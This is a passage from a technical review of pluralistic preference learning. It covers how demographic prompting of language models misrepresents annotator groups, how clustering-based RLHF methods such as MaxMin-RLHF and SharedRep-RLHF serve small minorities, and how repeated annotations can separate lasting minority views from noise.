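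Without a demographic prompt, the models generally matched white annotators better than Black or Asian annotators, and college-educated annotators better than others. Adding one slightly improved the average match for base models, which are trained only to continue text. For instruction-tuned models, which are also trained to follow requests, the average effect was close to zero.

That average hid declines for particular groups. When the researchers told instruction-tuned models to judge offensiveness as a Black annotator, the models' similarity to real Black annotators fell by 0.074. The drop was 0.035 for women and 0.087, or about a third of a step on the five-point scale, for Black women.

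The models seem to have followed stereotypes. Women's offensiveness ratings were only 0.003 above the overall average, on a scale from 0 to 1, but telling an instruction-tuned model to answer as a woman raised its ratings by 0.039. Black annotators' ratings were 0.052 above average, and telling the models to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. Asian annotators gave below-average politeness ratings, but telling the models to answer as an Asian person raised their ratings.

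Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Fallback to Frontline* for using models in a narrower role. They had models estimate the percentage of a group that would call a comment toxic, then compared the estimates with labels from at least 50 members of that group. For women, a single model estimate was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's labels.

That could help a project that can afford only a few annotators, but it's a weak standard. If 60 per cent of a group would call a comment toxic, the average of four members' labels has a typical error of about 24 percentage points. A model could match that while being wrong by 24 points every time. More human labels would reduce the error, but asking the model repeatedly would not remove a consistent bias.

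Amin and colleagues found that the model's error was larger for more specific groups, and generally for less common ones. People were also significantly better than most models at predicting how non-binary people's judgements of particular comments differed from men's. A model is therefore often least reliable for the groups that are hardest to recruit.

### Small and intersecting categories

A demographic breakdown can also hide people before anyone combines their judgements. Researchers may merge a small category with another, drop it because it has too few members, or never ask the question that would identify it.

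Ali and colleagues merged 98 "conservative" annotators with 110 who were "rather conservative" to get large enough samples. Only 18 of their annotators used they/them pronouns, and only six were American Indian or Alaska Native. The regression tables in the paper's extended version have no separate row for those six, so readers can't tell how their ratings compared with anyone else's.

Some demographic categories are listed in the results but include too few people for a clear result. On emotional awareness, Black annotators and Middle Eastern and North African annotators had the same estimated difference from white annotators, with an odds ratio of 1.436. The study reports this difference as a finding for its 138 Black annotators, but it was not statistically significant for the 23 Middle Eastern and North African annotators. A summary that lists only significant effects would give the impression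 that only the Black annotators differed.

Occhipinti and colleagues removed categories that were too small to give a stable spread of ratings. This left two genders and three racial groups, and excluded the non-binary, Hispanic or Latino, Native American and Pacific Islander annotators in the original data. Their study therefore could not test whether sociodemographic prompting misrepresents the excluded groups.

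Other categories are missing because a dataset lacks the relevant attribute. *Who and What?* (2026) lists gender as an available annotator characteristic for all four datasets it analyzes, but LGBTQ status for only one and trans status for only one other. Combining datasets can narrow the list further. In 2025, Orlikowski and colleagues could use only age, gender, race and education because all five of their datasets shared only those attributes.

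Even with complete records, breaking results down by one attribute at a time can hide a difference. Suppose a consultation has 100 young parents, 100 young non-parents, 100 older parents and 100 older non-parents. Sixty per cent of young parents and 60 per cent of older non-parents object to a proposal, but only 20 per cent of each of the other two groups do. The objection rate is then 40 per cent among young people, older people, parents and non-parents, so the designer sees the disagreement only by looking at age and parenthood together.

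As in the coffee survey, combining attributes soon leaves very few people in each group. Xu and colleagues used data on doctors' communication from 589 annotators, with eight background attributes, including occupation and trust in doctors. These annotators had 478 different combinations of attributes, so at least 367 combinations must have belonged to just one person, whose opinion would be the "group average".

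In four of the five datasets that Orlikowski and colleagues combined, the ten most common combinations of age, gender, race and education all belonged to white annotators. A rule that drops small combinations would therefore tend to keep detailed groups of white annotators and remove many of the others.

### What demographic groups are still good for

Demographic groups remain useful for deciding whom to recruit. A sample with almost no older people may miss something, even if older people don't all think alike. For the data on doctors' communication, Xu and colleagues recruited roughly equal numbers of white, Black and Asian annotators and annotators of other races. They note that people on the recruitment platform tend to be younger and more educated than the general population, so a sample balanced by race can still be unbalanced by age and education. Occhipinti and colleagues conclude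 that demographic prompting is no substitute for recruiting people from the groups of interest.

Demographic records also let a developer check whether a system makes larger errors for some people than for others. Occhipinti and colleagues found a harm to Black women's representation that would not have shown up in the overall average. The developer can train on individual ratings and use demographic records only to check the results, without assuming that a group's members agree.

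The check works only if the groups judged comparable material. In the 2023 toxicity study, predictions scored about 68 for men and 62 for women, but Orlikowski and colleagues caution against comparing scores between groups because the groups had mostly labelled different comments. The system may have modelled women's judgements less well, or the women may have happened to receive comments whose labels were harder to predict. A developer can separate these explanations by having people from each group judge the same items.

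## How do reward-learning methods cluster annotators, and how small a group survives?

A developer who doesn't know which demographic attributes matter can group annotators by their answers instead. The usual method alternates between fitting a reward model to each cluster and moving each annotator to the cluster whose model best predicts their choices. A small group benefits only if it gets its own cluster and supplies enough comparisons to train an accurate reward model.

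### Clustering by expectation-maximisation

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, combined this kind of clustering with the max-min objective. Their algorithm is a form of expectation-maximisation (EM), a technique for fitting a model when some facts, here each annotator's group, are missing from the data. It has four steps:

1. The developer chooses the number of groups and gives each one a starting reward model.
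2. For each annotator, the algorithm calculates how probable that person's recorded choices are under each reward model, by multiplying the Bradley-Terry probabilities of the individual choices. It assigns the annotator to the group whose model gives the highest result.
3. It refits each group's reward model using only comparisons from the annotators now in that group.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the groups settle.

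Small differences between the models add up over many choices. If one model gives each of an annotator's choices a probability of 0.7 and another gives each 0.6, the product of the first model's probabilities is about 4.7 times the second's after ten comparisons, and more than 2,000 times after 50. The algorithm can therefore easily put an annotator with only a few comparisons in the wrong group. Like this algorithm, several other methods for learning varied preferences need annotators' identities, as *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) points out.

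Once each group has a reward model, max-min training looks for the policy π that achieves

max over π of min over u of { E[r_u(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) }.

Here x is a prompt, y is the chatbot's response, and r_u is the reward model for group u. E is the average over prompts and responses, KL measures how far the policy has drifted from the starting model π₀, and β sets the penalty for drifting. In each round of training, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average score and adjusts the chatbot to raise that score. If another group then has the lowest average, the next round tries to raise that group's score instead.

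The result depends on how the groups' scores are aligned. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model doesn't change the gaps between scores, so all its predictions stay the same, but it could change which group counts as worst served. Comparisons alone don't determine a common zero point, so the developer has to choose one.

### What the first experiments found

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a pooled reward model must differ from a distinctive group's own reward model by at least an amount proportional to 1 − η, where η is the group's share of the data. This minimum is 1.9 times as large when a group supplies 5 per cent of the data as when the same group supplies half.

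Their first experiment used film reviews written by GPT-2, a small language model. Of the simulated annotators, 80 per cent preferred positive reviews and 20 per cent preferred short ones. Training on a pooled reward model produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while max-min training produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was a fairly easy case because the two preferences are compatible, whereas a single review can't satisfy both a group that wants it short and a group that wants it long.

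In a larger experiment, GPT-4 simulated the annotators. The researchers created three pairs of groups with different preferences and used 30 annotators from each group for training. EM sorted all of these annotators correctly by its fourth round.

The researchers also trained pooled reward models on one of these pairs, varying how far one group outnumbered the other. The pooled model predicted 70 per cent of the second group's choices when the groups were equal in size, and 49 per cent when the first group was twice as large. At ten to one it predicted only 42 per cent, so more often than not it favoured the response that the second group had rejected.

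The table shows how often GPT-4, judging by the second group's preferences, chose the trained chatbot's response over that of the chatbot before preference training.

| Pair of groups | Max-min | Pooled, equal groups | Pooled, second group outnumbered ten to one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| Second | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| Third | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

Chakraborty and colleagues describe the groups they clustered as equal in size, and they give only one max-min result for each pair. That result is 2 to 8 percentage points better than pooling equal groups, on a test of only 50 prompts. It is 10 to 15 points better than pooling when one group is ten times the size of the other, but both comparisons use the same max-min result. The experiment therefore supports max-min training for two equal groups, but doesn't show that it can protect a group that supplies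 one comparison in eleven.

### Why small groups get poor reward models

In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The majority again preferred positive reviews and the minority concise ones. The smaller the minority, the worse max-min training served it. The minority had to make up about 20 per cent of the population before its results came close to the majority's.

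The researchers told the algorithm who belonged to which group, so clustering mistakes can't explain the result. The explanation they give is that the minority's reward model has too little data. For a simple type of reward model, an upper limit on the error shrinks in proportion to

1 / √n,

where n is the number of comparisons from that group. In a dataset of 10,000 comparisons, a 5 per cent group supplies 500 and the majority supplies 9,500. The minority's error is then about √(9,500 / 500) = 4.4 times the majority's, if the groups' comparisons are equally informative. The ratio is 2 for a group of 20 per cent, 3 for 10 per cent and about 10 for 1 per cent.

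The 20 per cent threshold therefore depends on the size of the dataset. A 20 per cent group supplies 2,000 of 10,000 comparisons, and a 5 per cent group supplies the same number in a dataset of 40,000. The 5 per cent group's reward model should then be about as accurate as the 20 per cent group's, although the majority's will also improve. A developer can also collect extra comparisons from the small group alone, if someone knows who its members are.

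Max-min training can make a poor reward model more harmful. If the minority is the worst-served group, training maximises the score from the least reliable model, including its errors. The majority can suffer too. In another film-review experiment, with a minority of 1 per cent, the majority's average score was 0.445 when each group had a separate reward model and 0.693 when the models shared part of their structure.

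Identifying the worst-served group also takes data. Mukherjee and colleagues calculate how many comparisons are enough to do this reliably. The number grows with roughly the fourth power of 1/Δ, where Δ measures how clearly the worst-served group stands apart from the next, so halving Δ multiplies the number by about 16.

The worst-served group may be the majority. In a test on chatbot dialogues, the majority wanted helpful and harmless responses, while the minority cared only about helpfulness. The majority's average score was lower throughout, so the max-min objective prioritized the majority.

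### Sharing what the groups have in common

Mukherjee and colleagues propose learning the groups' reward models together. A reward model of the kind they analyse gives a weight to each of many features of a response. Their method, SharedRep-RLHF, writes the weights for group u as

θ_u = B w_u,

where B is a table of K traits that all groups share, and w_u records how much group u cares about each trait. If there are 1,000 features and two traits, a group's comparisons have to determine two numbers instead of 1,000. Everyone's comparisons help to determine the traits themselves.

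The paper derives an error limit that shrinks as the total number of comparisons grows, however few come from a particular group. That can't hold for the very smallest groups, because if a group supplied no comparisons, the data wouldn't determine its w_u. Sharing can reduce the number of comparisons a minority has to supply, but not to zero.

The researchers compared shared and separate reward models on two tasks, using max-min training for both. For film reviews, they changed the preferences from the earlier experiment so that the majority wanted short reviews and the minority wanted reviews that were positive and, to a lesser extent, short. For school mathematics problems, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted brief solutions and the minority mainly wanted detailed, step-by-step ones.

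The table shows how often a response scored higher with the minority than a response from a benchmark chatbot trained on the groups' true preferences.

| Minority share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared traits | Mathematics, separate models | Mathematics, shared traits |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 21.4% | 25.3% | 19.9% | 29.7% |
| 5% | 25.2% | 26.0% | 4.9% | 25.3% |
| 10% | 28.3% | 31.8% | 11.4% | 28.9% |
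| 15% | not tested | not tested | 30.5% | 24.9% |
| 20% | 24.0% | 31.5% | 31.7% | 22.8% |

Sharing traits helped at every minority share on film reviews. On mathematics, it helped most when the minority was small, but separate models did better when the minority reached 15 per cent, possibly because the minority then had enough data of its own and the shared traits only restricted what its model could learn.

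Other results in the table are harder to explain. On mathematics, separate models did much worse with a 5 per cent minority than with 1 per cent, and shared models did worse as the minority grew. More data should have had the opposite effect in both cases. Training may vary a lot from one run to the next, and if so, small differences in the table mean little.

The experiments also favored the method, because the researchers gave the two groups a preference in common. A minority whose main concern is unrelated to the majority's concerns would gain less. If K is small, the shared traits may not include that concern, since most of the comparisons that determine them come from the majority.

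SharedRep-RLHF also assumes that the developer knows each annotator's group. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest running the EM algorithm first if the groups are unknown, but their experiments don't include that step. Any annotators that EM put in the wrong group would make a small group's data less reliable.

### Choosing the number of clusters

EM produces as many clusters as the developer specifies. Chakraborty and colleagues correctly specified two, the number of groups they had created. With real annotators, nobody knows the right number, and specifying too few can leave a small group without its own cluster.

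The algorithm is designed to improve the combined fit to everyone's choices, so it tends to favour large groups, as k-means does. With only two clusters, for example, it may split a large group over a mild disagreement and leave a small group with unusual preferences clustered with people who disagree with them.

Some researchers use the data to choose the number of clusters. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, tried two to six clusters and picked the number with the best silhouette score, which compares how close people are to their own cluster and to the nearest other one, on a scale from −1 to 1. This gave the correct number, three, but the score was only 0.20. The clusters matched the true groups only partly, with an agreement of 0.44, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

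Other researchers choose the number of clusters for practical reasons. *Beyond Majority Voting* bases it on the smallest number of labels that any text received, with a preference for odd numbers to avoid tied votes between clusters. The experiments used three clusters for nearly every dataset and five for one. If each text has three labels, the method creates three clusters regardless of how many points of view the annotators hold.

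Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, leave the number of clusters to whoever deploys the system. Their method, PREC, trains one robot policy for each cluster and gives each user their cluster's policy. More clusters fit users better, but someone has to check every policy for safety. U.S. rules for powered medical exoskeletons, for example, require software validation, risk analysis and clinical evaluation. How many viewpoints get their own policy may therefore depend on the testing budget.

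### More data or better-matched data

Liu, Ghaffari and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Clustering of Preference Learning with Active-data Augmentation*, express the trade-off between bias and variance in a formula. They ask how far the policy learned for a user can fall short of the best policy for that user. If the comparisons cover the range of possible preferences well, the limit is roughly proportional to

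√(1/N) + g√m.

N is the number of comparisons the algorithm combines for this user, and m is the share that comes from people with different preferences. The developer sets g, the largest difference between two people's preferences at which the algorithm will still combine their data. The first term is noise and the second is bias.

For example, a user with only their own 100 comparisons has a noise term of 0.10 and no bias. Combining 1,000 comparisons from people with identical preferences cuts the noise to 0.03. But if half of the 1,000 come from people with different preferences and g is 0.1, the bias is 0.07 and the total is back to 0.10. Even with 100,000 comparisons in the same mix, the total stays above 0.07, because more data reduces the noise but not the bias. Small groups are especially exposed to this bias. If a 5 per cent group shares a cluster with everyone else, m is 0.95 for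 its members and only 0.05 for the majority.

Liu and colleagues' algorithm doesn't need to know the number of clusters. It estimates each person's preferences separately, with a margin of error, then combines two people's data only if their estimates would differ by less than a threshold g even after allowing for both margins. A person with very few comparisons has a wide margin, so the algorithm leaves them on their own instead of forcing them into the nearest cluster. This avoids bias, but the people who most need other people's data may not get any.

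The bias disappears if g is smaller than the smallest real difference between groups. But developers seldom know that difference, and a very small g leaves most people with only their own data. Liu and colleagues recommend a fairly small g when members of the same group differ slightly from one another.

They also consider asking the user for more comparisons, targeting the preferences that the existing data cover least. If the existing data are very uneven, one such comparison can be worth up to d ordinary ones, where d is the number of dimensions in the preference model. In their experiments, choosing 500 extra comparisons this way reduced the shortfall by 58 per cent compared with choosing them at random.

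In PREC, users label short clips of a robot's movement as good or bad. The method first learns a general description of the movements from everyone's clips, without using the labels, and then clusters users with a modified form of EM. Ordinary EM fits a cluster's reward model only to its members, so the model for a cluster of two or three people can be very unreliable. When PREC fits each cluster's model, it also gives every non-member a small weight, which Kim and colleagues call a leak.

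The leak affects small clusters most. Suppose there are 30 users with equal amounts of data, and each non-member has a weight of 0.05 compared with 1 for each member. The ten non-members supply 2 per cent of the total weight in a cluster of 20, while the 28 non-members supply 41 per cent in a cluster of two. The leak makes a small cluster's model more stable by moving it towards what everyone else wants.

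Despite its drawback, the leak raised satisfaction among the worst-off 30 per cent of users on all four simulated robots in Kim and colleagues' tests. The largest increase was from 0.36 to 0.48 and the smallest from 0.565 to 0.574, on a scale from 0 to 1. But the worst-off 30 per cent of 30 users is nine people, so their average could rise even if a group of two or three became worse off.

Partial pooling is a similar compromise. It moves each person's estimate towards the average, and moves it further when there is less data about that person. *PEBS* (2026) applies the idea to individual annotators, who use a 0-to-100 rating scale differently. For someone in a small minority, however, the average mostly reflects the judgements of people outside that minority.

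### Planted groups and real annotators

Most of these experiments used planted groups, in which the researchers invented the preferences and generated judgements from them. Planted groups let researchers check whether an algorithm put people in the right cluster, but they usually differ more clearly and consistently than real people do. In *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026) instead clustered annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. The table lists their study with the others.

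| Study | Number of groups | Source of the judgements | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Two, set in advance | Planted groups, simulated by rules and by GPT-4 | Responses from a trained chatbot |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Two, with known members | Planted groups, simulated by scoring rules | Responses from a trained chatbot |
| Kim and colleagues | Two, three or five, set by the deployer | 30 scripted users | Movements of simulated robots |
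| Gopinadh and colleagues | Three, chosen by silhouette score | 60 simulated raters in planted groups | Accuracy of the reward models |
| *Beyond Majority Voting* | Three or five, based on labels per text | Real annotators | Match with majority labels |
| Shashidhar and colleagues | Two | 21 real annotators | Accuracy of the reward models |

Kim and colleagues' scripted users placed different value on three qualities of movement, including stability and energy efficiency. The researchers altered up to 28 per cent of the labels to imitate human mistakes. With five clusters, PREC's grouping of users had a silhouette score of 0.54, against 0.27 for the best alternative, which estimated each user's preferences separately before clustering. When no mistakes were added, PREC with three or five clusters also satisfied users better than one policy for everyone or a separate policy for each user.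 Each user had labelled only 50 or 100 clips, and clustering should help most when users provide so few labels. The researchers plan to test the method with real people.

Gopinadh and colleagues' raters fell into three clusters, which preferred concise, detailed and technical answers respectively. Separate reward models for each cluster correctly predicted 67.9 per cent of choices, against 46.9 per cent for a pooled model. They also raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 40.3 to 63.5 per cent and narrowed the gap between the best- and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

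These results are weaker evidence about minorities than they appear to be. The paper calls two of the groups minorities, but all three had 20 members. The pooled model did worse than guessing, so it was a weak baseline. The test data contained only about 240 comparisons, or 80 per group if the groups were equally represented. At that size, each group's accuracy has a typical error of about five points, so the narrower gap could be due to chance, although the rise in overall accuracy is too large for that. Finally, the researchers used the reward models to score candidate answers but didn't train a chatbot on them, so the experiment can't show whether the improvement would survive training.

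*Beyond Majority Voting* has much more data from real annotators, with 40 datasets in 18 languages. In 25, the same few people labelled every text, so each person counted as a separate cluster. In the other 15, the researchers trained a model on each cluster's labels and combined the models' predictions by vote. The combined predictions matched the majority labels better than models of individual annotators did in 11 of the 15 datasets, and better than a model trained directly on majority labels, also in 11.

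In a dataset of Nigerian Pidgin posts, grouping the 11 annotators into three clusters raised the score from 24 to 51 out of 100. One reason for the improvement is that some annotators had supplied very few labels. One supplied 676, while another supplied 7,982. The smallest cluster still had labels for only 1,266 of about 11,200 training texts, so its model learned from far fewer examples than the models for the other two clusters.

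The test can't show whether minority views survived, because the correct answer was always the majority label. Suppose one cluster's model classifies a post as hateful and the other two don't, so the vote gives "not hateful". If most annotators also chose "not hateful", the test scores the vote as correct and would have scored the minority's answer as an error.

Shashidhar and colleagues found much smaller gains. A pooled reward model correctly predicted 52.1 per cent of the annotators' choices, and the models for the two clusters predicted 53.2 and 52.7 per cent, where guessing would get 50 per cent. The paper doesn't break down the pooled model's accuracy by cluster, so one cluster may simply have been easier to predict.

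The clusters may also be due to chance. The researchers represented each annotator by a list of numbers learned from that person's choices, then measured how similar the lists were. With eight numbers per person, the most similar reported pair had a similarity of 0.80, where 1 means the lists point in the same direction. But 21 people form 210 pairs, and random lists of eight numbers would produce about one pair at least that similar. With 16 numbers per person, the highest reported similarity was 0.45, for a different pair. Shuffling the annotators between clusters, as Orlikowski and colleagues did with demographic groups, would help show whether the clusters are real.

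## Can clustering tell a minority view from noise?

Suppose 1,000 annotators each compare responses A and B once, and 600 pick A. Two different populations could produce this result. In the first, everyone leans slightly towards A and picks it 60 per cent of the time, so there is no minority view. In the second, 600 people always pick A and a minority of 400 always pick B.

Recruiting more annotators doesn't help, because the expected split is 60 to 40 in both populations. The size of the minority isn't identifiable, which means that even unlimited data of the kind collected couldn't determine it. An algorithm that clustered people by their answers would find 400 "B supporters" in either population, but in the first, about 240 of them would pick A if asked again.

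Asking everyone the same question twice separates a minority view from noise. Suppose everyone in one population chooses A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, while in another population 60 per cent of people always choose A and 40 per cent always choose B. Two different people agree 52 per cent of the time in both populations. If the answers are independent, people in the first population repeat their own answer with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while people in the second always repeat theirs. It is therefore evidence of a minority view when people agree with themselves more often than with each other.

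Many populations fall in between. If 750 people pick A 80 per cent of the time and 250 always pick B, the overall split is still 60 to 40, and people asked twice give the same answer 76 per cent of the time. Both figures are the same if half the people pick A about 95 per cent of the time and the other half about 25 per cent. Two answers per person can therefore show that people have lasting differences, but not how many are on each side. A third answer would help, because 38 per cent of people would pick A all three times in the first mixture and 43 per cent in the second.

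The test can mislead if people remember their first answers. If half the people in the population without a minority repeat their first answer from memory, the repeat rate is again 76 per cent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that use personal information, reduced this risk by waiting three days and hiding the earlier choices. Ten participants preferred the same response both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68 per cent.

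### Lasting disagreement, passing noise and no opinion

Some people who pick B may have no preference. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) allow for this in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, a workshop paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). They assume that each annotator has a stable type, which sets the chances of preferring A, preferring B or having no preference on each item. They also assume that people with no preference pick at random when the interface forces a choice, and that a person's second answer depends on their type but not on their first answer.

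Under these assumptions, a 60-to-40 split could come from a population in which 20 per cent prefer A and 80 per cent have no preference. Half of the 80 per cent pick B by chance, and they are the only people who vote for B. Giving the B voters their own cluster would then protect a view that nobody holds.

Saravanan and colleagues prove that single forced choices reveal only the population's overall lean. Repeated answers add a measure of lasting disagreement. Count each A as +1 and each B as −1, and let τ be the variance, across people, of each person's long-run average answer. Then

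(rate at which two people disagree) − (rate at which one person's two answers disagree) = τ / 2.

When everyone picks A 60 per cent of the time, both rates are 48 per cent and τ is zero. When 60 per cent always pick A and the rest always pick B, the rates are 48 per cent and zero, so τ is 0.96. In the population where 80 per cent are indifferent, τ is 0.16, because they differ consistently from the people who prefer A.

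Repeats alone therefore can't prove that anyone prefers B. A "no preference" option shows how many people don't mind, but not whether the others' disagreement lasts, so the developer needs both the option and repeats. If people with no preference tend to pick, say, the longer response instead of choosing at random, forced choices may not even show which response more people prefer.

The tests of these results used only synthetic data that matched their assumptions. Real minorities may be harder to detect than the simulated ones. If 5 per cent of people always pick B and everyone else picks A 63 per cent of the time, the overall split is again 60 to 40. People asked twice give the same answer 55.8 per cent of the time, only 3.8 points more than if there were no minority. For a single item, almost 700 people would have to answer twice before that gap was twice its standard error. A minority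 that dissents on many items is easier to find, provided the developer can link each person's answers.

### Why three options can reveal more than two

In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) study what developers can learn when each person answers only once. They assume that each response has known features, such as relevance or style, that each user gives these features their own weights when valuing a response, and that choices between two responses follow the Bradley-Terry model.

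If half the users have one set of weights and the other half have the opposite, every comparison splits 50-50. Users who were all indifferent would produce the same data. The researchers conclude that one binary choice per user can't identify the distribution of preferences, even with infinitely many users.

Letting people choose the best of three responses can remove the ambiguity. Suppose half the users score a long answer at 2, a medium one at 0 and a short one at −2, and the other half reverse the scores. Choices between any two of the answers still split evenly. But when users see all three, 44 per cent pick the long answer, 44 per cent the short one and 12 per cent the medium one. Indifferent users would pick each a third of the time.

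For the general case, Chidambaram and colleagues rely on a 2012 theorem from econometrics. It shows that one choice per user, from at least three options, identifies the whole distribution of weights if there are infinitely many users and three other conditions hold:

- The distribution of weights must not have too many extreme values.
- The features of the responses must vary enough to separate one preference from another.
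- Users' weights must be independent of the prompts and responses they see.

The last condition often fails when people write their own prompts. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) warns that users' own objectives can confound preference data. For example, if programmers mostly ask about code and pick short answers, it is unclear whether they prefer short answers in general or only when asking about code.

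The researchers also built EM-DPO, an algorithm that combines expectation-maximisation with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. EM-DPO gives each annotator a probability of belonging to each type instead of placing them in one cluster. It then trains a separate chatbot for each type.

The test of EM-DPO used three invented personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one answer from each simulated user. The table shows how often the best available model for each personality predicted that personality's choices.

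| Training method | First personality (30% of users) | Its opposite (30%) | Third personality (40%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, choice of two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, choice of three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices improved results for the two opposed personalities, but those results remained far below those of models trained on large datasets with known personalities. Identifiability guarantees the right answer only with unlimited data, and results from a real dataset may fall well short of it.

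Binary choices can also work if each user makes enough of them. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a user's weights can be identified if the comparisons vary in as many independent ways as there are features. With 1,000 features, that takes at least 1,000 comparisons per user. The proof also assumes that the user's probability of picking each response is known, but a single answer gives only a rough indication of it.

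### How general is the problem?

The ICML 2026 paper *Position: Aggregate Preference Optimization Hides a Posterior Identifiability Failure for Pluralistic Alignment* argues more broadly that when subgroups have conflicting preferences, pooled comparisons can't reveal both the make-up of the subgroups and what each one wants, regardless of sample size.

In its simulations, two subgroups have opposing preferences over five attributes and make choices that follow the Bradley-Terry model. A single model fitted to everyone had a mean squared error of 0.008 on the pooled preferences, but 0.06 to 0.07 within the subgroups. In another simulation, the ratio of within-subgroup error to pooled error rose from 1.08 to 4.32 as the subgroups' preferences moved apart. A developer who checked only the overall fit would miss the larger errors within the subgroups.

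These figures show that a one-group model can hide disagreement, but not that a two-group model would fail too. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove that unlimited anonymous comparisons almost always determine both groups' sizes and scores if there are exactly two groups, each follows the Bradley-Terry model, and people compare at least five items. The exceptions would have zero probability if the groups' scores and sizes were chosen at random.

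Equal groups with exactly opposite preferences are an exception, which is why this theorem doesn't contradict the 50-to-50 example. The theorem also doesn't establish how much data is enough. Nearly equal groups with nearly opposite preferences produce comparisons close to 50 to 50, so separating them could take an enormous sample. Nobody knows whether real annotators form exactly two groups.

### When noise looks like a minority

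Clustering can also make careless or arbitrary answers look like a point of view. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that annotators often answer without a settled opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They examined PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbots' responses, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people rate the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100.

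A search of PRISM found 136 cases in which the same person had scored very similar material at least 15 points apart, but only 44 involved the same prompt, response and model. In one case, an annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real preference and 14 reflected preferences formed on the spot. They attributed four to confusion or inattention and one to a genuine but unsettled view. Because they selected cases that were already inconsistent, these proportions don't show how common each problem is among annotations in general.

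PluriHarms had no repeated prompts, but three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words. An annotator's two ratings of a pair differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version.

To test the effect on harm labels, Ghafouri and colleagues used a different measure of inconsistency. They sorted the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated

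inconsistency ratio = (variance of a person's ratings within a theme) / (variance expected for the same number of that person's ratings, drawn at random).

A ratio well below 1 means the person rated prompts on the same theme similarly. By this measure, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13.19 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Across annotators, the correlation between inconsistency and average harm rating was −0.65.

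The researchers then simulated small panels by repeatedly drawing five annotators and labelling a prompt harmful if most of them rated it above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn only from the more consistent half changed the labels of 17 prompts, while those drawn only from the less consistent half changed the labels of 11.

The paper's headline figure is that filtering out inconsistent annotators changed 18.6 per cent of majority labels. If that figure counts only the 17 prompts, the simulation covered about 91 prompts. If it combines both counts, the simulation covered about 150 prompts, and filtering changed only about 11 per cent of labels. Small panels can give different labels by chance, so comparing the results with those from randomly chosen halves would show how much of the change came from the filter.

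### Could filtering remove a sincere minority?

The inconsistency ratio doesn't measure whether annotators would give the same ratings again. Suppose two annotators rate five privacy prompts, three of them fairly harmless and two dangerous. One rates every prompt 90, and the other rates the harmless ones 10 and the dangerous ones 90. The first has a ratio of zero, while the second may have a ratio near 1, even if both would give the same ratings next week.

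The second annotator also has a lower average harm rating, so the 13-point gap may arise partly because the measure penalises annotators who see harm in only some prompts on a theme. If so, removing those annotators makes the labels stricter by excluding a sincere view, not by reducing noise.

Such a filter could also remove people who know a subject well. An annotator from a group that has reclaimed a slur may rate friendly uses at 5 and hostile uses at 95, and so look less consistent than an outsider who rates every use at 80.

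True repeat tests avoid this problem but still favour strong opinions. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the same response again in 73.9 per cent of comparisons when they had first called it "much better", and in 58.6 per cent when they had called it "slightly better". With 75 comparisons, the gap could be due to chance, but the Bradley-Terry model predicts that people with mild preferences will change their answers more often. The researchers used only 291 clear preferences, out of 821 usable judgments, to train and test their reward model. A view that many people hold mildly could largely disappear from data selected this way.

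Before removing inconsistent annotators, a developer can look at the items those annotators answered the same way twice. If those answers still differ systematically from everyone else's, the filter is probably removing a point of view. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting annotators produces better reward models.

### What data collection must include

Each annotator needs a stable identifier so that the developer can link that person's answers. The identifier can be a random code instead of a name.

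Estimating noise requires showing annotators some items twice. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5 to 8 per cent of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5 per cent adds $250 to a $5,000 project. But for someone who supplies only 50 judgments, 15 repeats would take up 30 per cent of them. Even with 20 repeats, the estimate of how often one person repeats their answer has a typical error of about 10 percentage points, so repeats are better for estimating noise across a group than for deciding whom to exclude.

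*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) shows how to make repeats more informative. Annotators rated how similar two responses were, then rated some pairs again after a long delay and in reverse order. Annotators' own ratings were highly stable, but agreement between annotators on overall similarity was only 0.37 (Krippendorff's alpha), which suggests lasting differences in judgement. The study also included pairs of identical responses, which can catch inattention without penalising an unusual opinion because the right answer isn't in dispute.

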